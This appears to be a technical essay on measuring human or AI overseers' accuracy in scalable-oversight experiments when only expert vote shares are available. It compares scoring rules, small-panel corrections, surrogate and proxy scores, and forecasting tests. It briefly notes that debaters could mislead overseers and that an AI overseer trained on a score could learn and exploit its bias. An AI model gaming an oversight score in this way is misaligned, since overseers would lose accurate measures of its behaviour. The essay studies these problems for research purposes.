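Calibration error is the squared gap between the average report and the average label in each group. Resolution measures how much the average label differs from group to group, so it is high when an overseer can tell contested items from clear ones. Suppose 90% of experts choose A on half of the items and 50% do on the rest. An overseer who always reports 0.7 has no calibration error and no resolution, and their squared distance from the labels is 0.04. An overseer who reports 0.8 on the first half and 0.4 on the second is always 10 points too low, but their resolution is 0.04 and their squared distance is only 0.01.

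The last term measures how much the labels vary from item to item, not how much experts disagree within an item, although Kohli calls it "irreducible". If an overseer reports every label exactly, their resolution equals this term and their squared distance is zero.

### Correcting for a small panel

The chance variation in a small panel's vote shares adds to the measured distance. If πₖ is the share of all experts who would choose option k, the average squared distance between a report and the votes of n independent experts is

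(sum of (pₖ − πₖ)²) + (1 − sum of πₖ²) / n

Suppose 60% of all experts would choose A. If only the probability of A is scored, the added constant is 0.024 with ten experts and 0.08 with three. An overseer who reports exactly 0.6 therefore has an average squared distance of 0.08 from the share choosing A in panels of three. That is twice the squared distance between a report of 0.8 and the true share.

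Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, derive a correction for medical images that several experts have labelled. For each item, the designer subtracts

(sum of qₖ(1 − qₖ)) / (n − 1)

from the squared distance, using the observed vote shares for q. The divisor is n − 1 because the votes of a small panel understate how much experts disagree. For a panel that splits six to four, the correction is 0.027 when counting one option. In simulations where the true distance was zero, the corrected estimates came much closer to zero than the uncorrected ones.

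The correction needs at least two votes per item. It can make the distance on a single item negative, so only the average over many items is meaningful. It also assumes that the experts are sampled at random and answer independently, so it is less reliable when the same panel labels every item.

Mimori and colleagues also show that the full expected Brier score needs no correction, because chance variation increases the squared distance and reduces the panel's apparent disagreement by the same amount. The correction is also unnecessary when overseers face the same items and panels, since everyone's distance rises equally. It matters when panels differ in size, or when a researcher wants to measure the absolute distance between overseers and expert opinion. KL divergence has a similar bias but no equally simple correction. In the same example, a report of exactly 0.6 has an average divergence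 of 0.21 from panels of three.

### Absolute distance rewards exaggeration

Some researchers use absolute distance, also called Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between p and q without squaring them. It is easy to understand, and a report that matches q exactly scores zero, but it is not a proper scoring rule.

Suppose 60% of experts would choose A, and the designer scores each report against one expert's vote. Counting one option, a report of p costs 1 − p when the expert chose A and p otherwise, so the average cost is

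0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p

The penalty keeps falling as p rises, from 0.48 for reporting 0.6 to 0.40 for reporting 1.0, so even an overseer who knows exactly how experts are divided scores best by reporting 1.0.

A panel of a few experts reduces this problem but does not remove it. The best report under absolute distance is the median of the overseer's expected distribution of vote shares, which can be extreme on a small panel. If 80% of all experts would choose A, three independent experts will all choose A 51% of the time, so the median share, and therefore the best report, is 100%. With many votes, the observed share is usually close to the true one, so the incentive to exaggerate is small. For example, *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2024) measures absolute distance from the answers of 100 crowd workers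 per item.

Absolute distance is also used with much smaller panels. In the LeWiDi competition, teams predict the distribution of annotators' answers to pieces of text. Leonardelli and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, explain that the organisers replaced the log score with absolute distance on two of the four data sets. On the other two, which used rating scales, they chose Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale probability has to move. Wasserstein distance has the same flaw as absolute distance because it also adds up absolute differences. The data set on irony had about five annotators per item, and the one on paraphrases had four.

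The winning entry may have benefited from exaggerating its predictions. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, estimated a distribution over each annotator's possible answers and averaged these distributions to predict the split. On two of the data sets, they instead submitted an equal mix of that average and their single best guesses, because the mix scored better on development data. Mixing in single guesses makes a prediction more extreme, which the scoring rule rewards, but it may also have corrected estimates that were too cautious. The better score is therefore only suggestive evidence of exaggeration.

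### Is the log score paradoxical?

The LeWiDi organisers changed their measure because of an analysis of cross-entropy, another name for the expected log score. In *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024) listed properties that a measure for soft labels should have and found that cross-entropy lacked most of them. For items with two options, they recommended absolute distance or Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences).

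Rizzi and colleagues call it unfair that cross-entropy can give perfect predictions different scores on different items. When annotators split evenly and a model predicts an even split, cross-entropy is 0.693. When they split nine to one and the model predicts that exactly, it is 0.325. But these scores are the entropies of the two labels, and subtracting the entropy leaves a KL divergence of zero in both cases. Rizzi and colleagues give this decomposition but do not use it to correct the score.

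They also object that cross-entropy changes when the label and the prediction are swapped. A prediction of 0.5 for a label of 0.83 scores 0.693, and a prediction of 0.83 for a label of 0.5 scores 0.979. Most of this gap comes from the difference in the labels' entropy, and the KL divergences are much closer, at 0.24 and 0.29. The remaining asymmetry is not a defect in a scoring rule, because the label and the prediction have different roles. It can be worse to sound confident when experts are split than to sound unsure when they mostly agree.

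Entropy does not explain another of their examples. If nine of ten annotators choose A, a prediction of 0.7 scores 0.44 and a prediction of 1.0 scores 2.76, although 1.0 is closer to 0.9. The log score penalises the prediction of 1.0 heavily because it gives no probability to an answer that one annotator in ten chose. A milder version occurs even when no answer is given zero probability. Reports of 0.99 and 0.8 have squared distances from the label of 0.008 and 0.010, but KL divergences of 0.14 and 0.04. The report of 0.99 therefore does better than 0.8 under the Brier score but worse under the log score.

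This disagreement is about which errors are worse, and calling one score paradoxical doesn't settle it. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice should depend on the application. The log score is better suited to an experiment when the main concern is that a protocol will make overseers dismiss an answer some experts hold.

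Rizzi and colleagues also recalculated the results of the 2023 competition. Switching from cross-entropy to absolute distance changed the rank of 79% of teams, by 2.1 places on average. These changes must come from how the two measures treat errors, because every team predicted the same items and so faced the same label entropy. Cross-entropy's heavy penalties for near-zero probabilities probably account for many of them.

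Absolute and Euclidean distance produced almost identical rankings, but this does not show that either is right. On an item with two options, Euclidean distance is absolute distance divided by √2, so both reward exaggeration when panels are small. Squaring the Euclidean distance gives a proper score.

### Answers that no expert chose

The log score has no upper limit, and it is infinite if an overseer gives zero probability to an answer that even one expert chose. Software usually avoids this by replacing zero with a tiny number, but the choice of number can largely determine the score. The score of 2.76 in the example from Rizzi and colleagues is 0.1 × −ln(10⁻¹²), so their software apparently replaced zero with 10⁻¹². The same prediction would score about 0.69 with a minimum of 0.001, which Li and colleagues used, and about 0.47 with a minimum of 0.01.

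The opposite problem arises when no expert chose an answer. Nobody on the invented panel chose D, so the term for D in the expected log score is 0 × ln p(D), and an overseer can give D a probability of zero without penalty. If an eleventh expert then chose D, that overseer's penalty would become infinite.

Smoothing the label gives D a small probability, so overseers can no longer safely rule it out. But under the log score, any overseer who reports zero for D now immediately gets an infinite score. A designer who uses this score should therefore smooth the label, set a minimum report, such as 0.01, and tell overseers about it beforehand.

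The direction of the KL divergence matters here too. Pavlovic and colleagues measure it from the human label to the prediction, as the log score does. In the other direction, the terms are pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ). An overseer who gives D even a 1% chance then gets an infinite penalty, because nobody voted for D.

The Brier score avoids these problems. Giving zero probability to an answer with 10% of the votes adds only 0.01 to the squared distance, and a vote for D from an eleventh expert would change the score only slightly. The Brier score is probably the better default for panels of about ten.

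### Which measure do experts prefer?

Researchers have proposed several other measures. Plank lists Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the label and the prediction from their midpoint and is always finite. Another is entropy correlation, which measures whether a model is unsure about the same items as people. It ignores whether the model and the people favour the same answers, so an overseer who gives 0.9 to B whenever experts give 0.9 to A would get a perfect score. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) lists KL divergence, cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence among the measures researchers have used to compare AI judges with people.

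In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) asked experts to judge models' predictions directly. They used descriptions of legal problems from people seeking help in Australia. An average of 5.5 practising lawyers per description had marked which of 33 areas of law applied, and the models predicted the share of lawyers who would choose each area.

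In the test, lawyers read a description and marked the areas themselves. They then saw the real shares and a model's predicted shares, without being told which was which, and chose the more accurate one, both or neither. Kurniawan and colleagues correlated each measure with how often the lawyers chose the model's prediction:

| Measure | Correlation with lawyers' choices |
|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (reversed, so higher is better) | 0.692 |
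| Soft micro F1 | 0.611 |
| Hard micro F1 | 0.442 |
| Hard macro F1 | 0.318 |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.291 |
| Entropy correlation | −0.196 |

Kurniawan and colleagues introduced soft micro F1. When each item has one answer, it equals the overlap between p and q, which is 1 minus half the absolute distance between them. They write in their abstract that soft micro F1 correlates best with human preference, but Jensen-Shannon divergence has the higher correlation in their results. Only the top two correlations were statistically significant. The comparison covered only about 25 combinations of models and training methods, so the difference between soft micro F1 and Jensen-Shannon divergence could easily be chance.

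The study is weak evidence for choosing a score in an oversight experiment. It covers one data set, in which several areas of law could apply to the same problem, and does not test the Brier score. Kurniawan and colleagues left out cross-entropy and KL divergence because they expected both to correlate highly with measures already included.

We also can't tell from the lawyers' preferences how overseers would respond to a score. Jensen-Shannon divergence looks accurate to experts but is not a proper score against single votes. If 60% of experts would choose A, an overseer minimizes the expected penalty by reporting a probability of about 0.66 for A. This matters for people or models that learn what the score rewards, but little for a model whose predictions are already fixed.

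### Telling overseers what to predict

Even a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only about the quantity it scores. Suppose an overseer is 95% sure that B is correct but knows that only 30% of the experts chose it. If only B's squared error counts, the expected Brier score against the vote shares is 0.63 for reporting 0.95 and 0.21 for reporting 0.3, so the overseer scores best by reporting 0.3. If B turns out to be correct, the ordinary Brier score for that report is 0.49, compared with 0.0025 for the honest 0.95.

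The conflict arises because the score measures whether the overseer's distribution matches the experts'. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is different from the quality of a decision. If the instructions ask how likely B is to be correct, overseers who answer honestly lose points when they disagree with the panel. Those who see their scores may learn to predict the panel instead, and the designer will not know which question each person answered.

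A label that gives the probability of truth only partly solves the problem. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) notes that the Brier score remains proper when the label is a posterior probability, meaning the probability that an answer is true given the available evidence. But if the overseer notices something the panel missed, the label won't reflect it, and the overseer will still score best by predicting the label.

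The instructions should therefore state which quantity the label measures. Li and colleagues define their target as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer one reply. An oversight experiment could ask, "If one qualified expert answered this question, how likely would they be to choose B?" It could separately ask how likely B is to be correct. The designer would score the first answer against the vote shares, and would score the second only on items with a settled answer. The overseer in the example could honestly answer 0.3 to the first question and 0.95 to the second.

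## When a score against experts measures the truth

If an overseer notices something that the experts missed, even a perfectly calibrated label gives them no credit for it. Expected accuracy therefore estimates how often an overseer is right only under two conditions:

1. The label is calibrated.
2. The overseer's answer carries no information about the truth beyond the experts' votes.

If the labels are calibrated, A is true on 70% of the two-option items where the label gives A a probability of 0.7. An overseer who flips a coin on each of these items will choose A on about half of them, and A will be true on about 70% of that half. A credit of 0.7 for each choice of A therefore matches how often those choices are right. An overseer who can partly tell when A is true will be right more than 70% of the time when choosing A, but will still get a credit of 0.7 for each choice.

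The size of the gap follows from the definition of covariance. Among items with the same votes, let r(k) be the probability that the overseer chooses answer k, and q(k) the probability that k is true. The probability that the overseer chooses k and is right is then

r(k) × q(k) + Cov(overseer chooses k, k is true | votes)

Summed over the answers, the products r(k) × q(k) give expected accuracy, and the full expressions give true accuracy. So

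true accuracy − expected accuracy = average over items of (sum over k of Cov(overseer chooses k, k is true | votes))

The covariance is positive if the overseer chooses k more often when k is true, and negative if they choose it more often when it is false, perhaps because a persuasive debater misled them. It is zero for an overseer who always names the most popular answer, because their choice never varies among items with the same votes.

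Calibration alone is a weak requirement. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that labels can be perfectly calibrated even if they are the same for every item. If A is true on half of all items, a label of 0.5 on every item is calibrated, but it gives every overseer the same score of 0.50.

Real labels can be miscalibrated too. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) uses soft labels to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. If one of two answers has probability q, someone who always picks the likelier answer is wrong with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. The estimate is the average of these probabilities, which equals 1 minus the highest possible expected accuracy. Ushio and colleagues show that the method failed on a collection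 of small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people, where a vision model made fewer errors than the estimated minimum. They explain that the people saw shrunken images, while the answer key effectively came from the full-size ones, so the soft labels were too uncertain.

Their remedy is isotonic calibration, which fits a non-decreasing curve that maps raw labels to the observed frequency of the truth. Fitting the curve requires items with known answers, and answers with higher raw labels must already be more likely to be true. Vote shares may not meet this second condition. In the earlier example with shared traps, A has a 50% chance of being true when ten experts split evenly, but only a 38% chance when they vote six to four for A.

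### One hundred items

Suppose ten experts split seven to three on each of 100 two-option items, and the majority is right on 70 of them. The label gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.7 on every item, so it is calibrated. The table compares four overseers, with the Brier score computed on only one of the two options.

| Overseer | Items right | Items agreeing with majority | Expected accuracy | Brier score against the truth | Expected Brier score against the label |
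|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the majority and reports 0.7 for its answer | 70 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Guesses at random and reports 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Is right on 90 items and reports 0.9 for their own answer | 90 | 66 | 0.564 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Knows every answer and reports 1 | 100 | 70 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |

The overseer who is right on 90 items has the same 90% success rate whether or not the majority is right. They agree with the majority on 63 of the 70 items where it is right and on 3 of the 30 where it is wrong, so they agree on 66 in all. Their expected accuracy is 0.66 × 0.7 + 0.34 × 0.3, or 0.564. The covariance between the overseer choosing the majority's answer and that answer being right is 0.63 − 0.66 × 0.70, or 0.168, and the covariance for the other answer is the same. The two add up to 0.336, which is the gap between the expected accuracy and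 the true accuracy of 0.9.

If a protocol led this overseer to follow the majority instead, their score would rise by almost 14 points while their true accuracy fell by 20. If they learned every answer from a protocol, their score would rise by only 1.6 points. For any overseer whose success rate *a* does not depend on whether the majority is right, expected accuracy on these items is 0.42 + 0.16*a*. This measure ranks such overseers correctly but shrinks the differences between them to about a sixth of their true size.

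The Brier score is even more misleading here. An overseer who knows every answer has an average loss of 0.42, which is twice the loss from repeating the label and more than the loss from always reporting 0.5. If the label is calibrated, the ordinary Brier score against the truth equals the expected score under the label minus twice the covariance between the report and the truth, given the votes. For the overseer who knows every answer, that covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so subtracting twice that amount reduces the loss from 0.42 to zero.

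You can't tell from the score alone how large the gap is. An overseer who agrees with the majority on 66 items scores 0.564 whichever 66 they are. The overseer is right on only 36 items if those 66 include all 30 of the majority's mistakes, and on 96 if they include none.

On two-option items, the gap is 2q(1 − q) multiplied by the difference between how often the overseer chooses A when A is true and how often they choose it when A is false. The gap can be as large as 0.095 at q = 0.95 and 0.42 at q = 0.7. Soft labels therefore measure accuracy least reliably on contested items, which are the main reason to use them. The problem also grows as oversight improves, because a protocol that lets non-experts outperform experts gives the non-experts information that the expert votes lack.

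The soft AUROC that Lionetti and colleagues use for ranking images has the same weakness. A model loses credit for correctly spotting disease that most radiologists missed.

### Agreement as a lower limit

A designer who doesn't know the truth may still be able to put a lower bound on an overseer's accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that a model's agreement with human labels never exceeds its true accuracy if, where the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.

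The overseer who is right on 90 items meets this condition, since they are right on 27 of the 30 items where the majority is wrong. Their 66% agreement with the majority is a valid but very loose lower limit on their accuracy. The majority-follower breaks the condition because they repeat all of the majority's mistakes. They agree with the majority on 100% of items but are right on 70%.

Xu and colleagues also show that the average annotator's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between annotators. For example, independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time on two-option items agree on 68% of them, so the upper limit on their accuracy is the square root of 0.68, or about 82%. This limit assumes that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. If the lower limit on a model's accuracy is above this upper limit, the model is more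 accurate than the average annotator. By this test, several models for sentiment analysis and natural language inference were probably already superhuman in 2021.

That conclusion depends on the models not copying the annotators' errors. Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on artificial tasks with known answers, but a language model trained on human labels could easily learn the annotators' habits along with the task. An oversight experiment has the same problem if its overseers or debaters learned from the same sources as the experts.

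### Proxies for the truth

Another approach is to find a substitute for the missing answer that makes the scores come out right on average. Witkowski and colleagues developed proxy scoring rules for forecasts that take a long time to resolve, such as whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030. The rule replaces the outcome with a proxy t, a number between 0 and 1 such as an adjusted average of other people's forecasts. A forecaster who reports p earns

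1 − (p − t)²

They prove that this rule is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average value equals the event's true probability, whatever that probability is. An unbiased proxy can still be wrong on every question, because its variance lowers every forecaster's expected score by the same amount.

A calibrated label can still be a biased proxy. Labels are calibrated if, among items with the same label, the answer is true as often as the label predicts, but they are unbiased only if, among items with the same true probability, they average to that probability. Suppose the majority in the 100-item example is equally reliable whether A is true or false. On items where A is true, the label gives A 0.7 in 70% of cases and 0.3 in the rest, so it averages 0.58, whereas an unbiased proxy would average 1.

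Adjustment can't fix this for a question that already has an answer. The true probability is 1 or 0, and numbers from 0 to 1 can average 1 only if they are all 1, or average 0 only if they are all 0. So the only unbiased proxy is the answer key, which the experimenter doesn't have.

The idea fits forecasts better, because the outcome may still depend on chance and the true probability can be something like 0.7. Even for forecasts, Witkowski and colleagues expect any proxy built from a crowd's forecasts to be slightly biased. They consider it unlikely that forecasters would know the bias, which they would need to know to exploit it. An AI overseer trained on the score, however, could learn the bias from feedback.

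### Correcting for known error rates

Surrogate scoring rules accept a biased key and correct the score for it. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, introduced them for questions with two outcomes, 1 and 0. The designer has a noisy key, such as one expert's vote or the majority's, and knows two error rates:

e⁺ = probability that the key is 0 when the truth is 1

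e⁻ = probability that the key is 1 when the truth is 0

Let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the scores that a proper rule would give a report p under each outcome. The corrected scores are

if the key is 1: ((1 − e⁻) × S(p, 1) − e⁺ × S(p, 0)) / (1 − e⁺ − e⁻)

if the key is 0: ((1 − e⁺) × S(p, 0) − e⁻ × S(p, 1)) / (1 − e⁺ − e⁻)

When the truth is 1, the key is 1 with probability 1 − e⁺ and 0 with probability e⁺. If we average the two corrected scores with these weights, the S(p, 0) terms cancel and S(p, 1) remains. When the truth is 0, the average is likewise S(p, 0). On average, overseers therefore get the score they would get against the truth. The formula fails if the two error rates add up to 1, because the key is then unrelated to the truth.

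In the 100-item example, both error rates are 0.3. If S is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, an overseer scores 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.75, for agreeing with the majority and −0.3 / 0.4, or −0.75, for disagreeing. An overseer who agrees on 66 items and disagrees on 34 averages 0.90, which is their true accuracy.

There is a shorter way to reach the same figure. An overseer with accuracy a agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at a rate of 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a), or 0.30 + 0.40a. Solving for a gives

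a = (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.90

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Researchers now use it when an imperfect AI model judges another model's answers, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies it to people who sometimes make mistakes when checking a model's answers.

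The correction makes the result much noisier. Dividing by 0.40 multiplies the standard error by 2.5, so the estimate of 0.90 from 100 items has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points with a true answer key. If the majority were right only 55% of the time, the designer would have to divide by 0.10.

The error rates also have to be estimated. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected an AI judge's estimates of how often recommended titles were missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, it had only three labelled examples of missing titles, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction couldn't recover any of them, because it only rescales the judge's reports.

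Designers without known answers can estimate the experts' error rates from how often the experts agree. Liu, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, do this with at least three reports per item and prior knowledge of which outcome is more common. They assume that the experts' errors are independent given the truth and that the error rates are the same on every item.

With more than two options, the designer needs a full table of error rates, as in the Dawid-Skene model, which means 12 rates for four options. Liu and colleagues caution that these rates are unlikely to be stable, because option A on one question has nothing in common with option A on the next. The designer could instead assume that all wrong answers are equally tempting, but question writers often include one especially plausible wrong answer. Suppose the majority is right 70% of the time, the overseer is right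 60% of the time, and both choose the same wrong answer whenever they err. If their errors are otherwise independent, they agree on 54% of items. A correction that assumes equally tempting wrong answers would then estimate the overseer's accuracy as (0.54 − 0.10) / 0.60, or 73%, instead of 60%.

### When overseers and experts make the same errors

The correction gives the majority-follower an accuracy of (1.00 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 1.75, which is impossible. If this overseer reports 0.7 for the majority's answer, their corrected Brier score is −0.21, although a real Brier score can't be negative. The correction fails because the overseer makes the same errors as the experts, so the majority agrees with all of the overseer's answers, right or wrong. The formula assumes that the majority agrees with only 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

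A designer can tell that an impossible score is wrong, but milder dependence can produce a believable score that is badly inflated, even if nobody copies anyone. Suppose half of the items are easy and half are hard. The majority is right on 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. An overseer is right on 95% and 65%, or 80% overall, and their errors are independent of the majority's within each group. They agree with the majority on 86% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, an average of 68%. The correction turns this into (0.68 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 95%, which is 15 points too high solely because the overseer and the majority find the same items hard.

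Estimating the error rates separately for easy and hard items removes the bias on the easy ones. On the hard items, the majority is right only half the time, so the denominator is zero and the majority's votes are useless for checking the overseer.

This is a serious objection to using the correction in oversight experiments, because experts and overseers are likely to find the same questions hard. The risk is greatest when comparing protocols, because one protocol may make overseers' errors more like the experts' than another does. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies the corresponding assumption for AI judges. Reusing a judge's error rates for several models works only if those rates are the same for all of them.

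The paper also considers a method that avoids this assumption by measuring each model directly on some items with known answers. In terms of overseers, the estimate is

accuracy on known items + λ × (agreement with experts on the other items − agreement with experts on known items)

where the designer chooses the weight λ to reduce noise. The experts' votes serve only to adjust a direct measurement. If the majority-follower is right on 70% of the known items, the estimate stays at 70%, since their agreement with the majority is 100% on both sets.

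This is probably the safest fix when it is available. It requires known items that resemble the others, including in difficulty, and these are hard to find for contested questions. If the known items are mostly easy, the overseer will look more accurate on the rest than it is.

### Asking experts what the answer is not

A cardiologist may be able to rule out a heart condition without knowing what illness the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama) estimates accuracy from such judgements.

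Each of the K options belongs to one specialist. For each item, the experimenter picks a specialist at random and asks whether their option is the answer. A "yes" gives the item an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one option. Because the choice of specialist is random, every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

A right answer always avoids the ruled-out option, and a wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2) / (K − 1). If the overseer avoids the ruled-out option on a fraction w of items, the unbiased estimate of their accuracy is

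(K − 1) × w − (K − 2)

With four options, an overseer who avoids a randomly chosen wrong option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Someone who guesses at random avoids it 75% of the time and gets an estimate of 25%, which is their true accuracy.

The researchers tested the method by estimating the accuracy of small OpenAI models. The table shows averages over three runs, each with 300 labels per method (120 for GPQA).

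| Test set | Options | Accuracy on the full answer key | Estimate from ruled-out options | Standard deviation of that estimate | Standard deviation with ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0% | 77.0% | 8.0 points | 2.4 points |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5% | 59.2% | 9.4 points | 4.4 points |
| MATH | 5 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 7.7 points | 2.9 points |

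The estimates from ruled-out options are close on average but noisy. The number of ruled-out options needed to match the precision of one ordinary label is 1 + (K − 2) / a, where K is the number of answer options and a is the overseer's accuracy. That is about 3 for MedQA and 11 for MMLU-Pro. For an overseer that is right 20% of the time on 16-option questions, it is 71. Combining 300 ordinary labels (120 for GPQA) with K − 1 times as many ruled-out options gave estimates that were off by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the ordinary labels alone.

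Two systems that design AI workflows automatically also used ruled-out options as guidance. Their workflows outperformed hand-designed ones on all three test sets tried.

No experts took part in these experiments. The ruled-out options were generated from existing answer keys, so every rejection was correct. The results confirm that the formula works, but they don't show that real experts can supply the labels it needs.

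Expert errors would bring back the earlier problem. Suppose there are four options and specialists reject the true answer 10% of the time when it is their own option. About 3% of the ruled-out options would then be true answers. An overseer who is always right would have an estimated accuracy of only 90%, while one who made the same mistakes as the specialists on those items would appear perfect.

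An experimenter also can't get these labels from an ordinary vote by ruling out the options that no expert chose. Experts tend to pass over the least plausible options, which overseers also avoid. If overseers never choose them, the formula gives every overseer an accuracy of 100%. The method therefore needs an expert for each option, a random choice of which expert to ask, and rejections that are almost always right.

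## Tests in forecasting, where the truth arrives later

Forecasting questions eventually resolve, so researchers can score people against their peers first, score them against the outcomes later, and see how well the two scores agree.

### Picking the better of two forecasters

Witkowski and colleagues ran this check on data from the Good Judgment Project, which supplied geopolitical forecasts to the US intelligence community. The questions date from 2013 and 2014, and one was whether Angela Merkel would win the next election for German chancellor. For each question, the researchers averaged each person's forecasts from the first seven days. This left 5,728 forecasts from 426 people on 98 questions.

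The proxy for the outcome was the extremised mean, which is the average forecast with its odds squared, so an average of 75% (3 to 1) became 90% (9 to 1).

The researchers then took the 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, they repeatedly drew two separate random sets of questions. The first set always had 30 questions, and they used the real outcomes to determine which forecaster did better on it. The second set had 1 to 30 questions, and they picked its winner twice, once using the outcomes and once using only the crowd's forecast. When the second set had 30 questions, the outcome-based winner matched the first set's winner 71% of the time, and the crowd-based winner matched it 65% of the time.

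These figures understate both methods, because luck still affects a score based on 30 outcomes, so the winner on the first set is sometimes the worse forecaster. Let c be the probability that 30 outcomes identify the better one. Two sets agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.71 = c² + (1 − c)²

which gives c = 0.82. If the crowd-based score is right with probability s, it agrees with the first set when

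0.65 = 0.82s + 0.18(1 − s)

which gives s = 0.73. The crowd's forecasts therefore identified the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for real outcomes. A coin flip would manage 50%, so the crowd provided about 70% of the improvement that outcomes did.

Both estimates are probably a little high, because the equations treat every pair of forecasters as equally hard to tell apart. Suppose 30 outcomes identify the better forecaster 95% of the time for half of the pairs and 59% of the time for the rest. Two sets of 30 outcomes would still agree 71% of the time, but the average success rate would be 77%.

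With four questions or fewer, the crowd-based score did slightly better than the outcome-based one. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one person forecasts 70% while another forecasts 90%. The event will probably happen, and the 90% forecast will then get the better score, despite being less accurate. If the forecasts are scored against a crowd forecast of 75% instead, the 70% forecast scores better whether or not the event happens. Over many questions, the luck in the outcomes averages out, but any bias in the crowd's forecasts remains. From five questions onwards, the crowd-based score improved more slowly than the outcome-based one and seemed to level off below it.

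The crowd did better at a different task, identifying which forecaster would get the better outcome-based score on the same 30 questions. It was right 71% of the time, the same rate as using real outcomes from 30 other questions. An experimenter who wants to know which of two overseers did better on the items at hand has the same task, and at that rate would pick the wrong one 29% of the time.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

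Surrogate scoring rules, which correct for the error rates of a noisy answer key, have also been tested against known answers. Liu and Chen used seven sets of yes-or-no questions: three on US state capitals, two on art prices, one on general knowledge and one on identifying skin lesions. They estimated people's error rates from how often people agreed, computed corrected Brier scores without the answers, and compared these with the true scores. The mean squared error was 0.002 to 0.008 on six sets and 0.02 on the skin lesions. An error of 0.02 means that a typical estimate was off by about 0.14, which is a lot when perfect forecasts and always answering 50% score only 0.25 apart.

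The method probably went wrong by underestimating people's error rates. On the skin lesions, people wrongly answered "no" 29% of the time and wrongly answered "yes" 43% of the time, but the method estimated 13% and 29%. On general knowledge, both estimates were 14 percentage points too low. People probably shared mistakes on these questions, whereas the method assumes that errors are independent. It did better on the art prices, where it correctly estimated that people were wrong more often than right about one of the two classes.

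Liu and Chen also used a forecasting competition in which more than 1,000 people predicted over 100 geopolitical events in six months. The surrogate scores came close to the true Brier scores. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the technique to confidence in scientific claims, which is closer to what overseers judge, but illustrates the technique's accuracy with art prices.

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) compared five peer-based scores on 14 data sets. Two were proxy and surrogate scores, and the other three reward people whose answers correlate with someone else's. Seven of the data sets are described above, and the other seven came from two forecasting tournaments.

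All five scores identified better forecasters. The top 5% of people by peer score had an average Brier score of about 0.30, compared with about 0.45 for the full group, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 where always answering 50% earns 0.5. About half of the people in the top 30% by each score were in the top 30% by all five. Of the people in this shared group, about 60% really were in the top 30% of forecasters, twice the share expected from a random draw.

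Wang and colleagues then averaged only the forecasts of the people with the best peer scores, usually the top tenth. The plain average of this group's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.22 to 0.23 over the 14 data sets, depending on which peer score they used, compared with 0.29 for the average of everyone's forecasts.

Much of this success came from crowds that were already good. The majority was right on 86% to 96% of the yes-or-no questions in the tournaments, but on only 58% to 76% in the other seven data sets, where selecting people by peer score had widely varying results. It cut the Brier score from 0.35 to between 0.11 and 0.13 on two of the state-capital sets, perhaps because someone who knows one capital tends to know others. It made little difference on skin lesions, and on one set of art prices it raised the Brier score from 0.47 to at least 0.52, which is worse than always answering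 50%.

### Paying people to predict other people

These methods ask people for the truth and score them against a crowd. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser asks forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say and pays them for coming close. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody can resolve, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. Two groups of people with strong track records work separately, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast.

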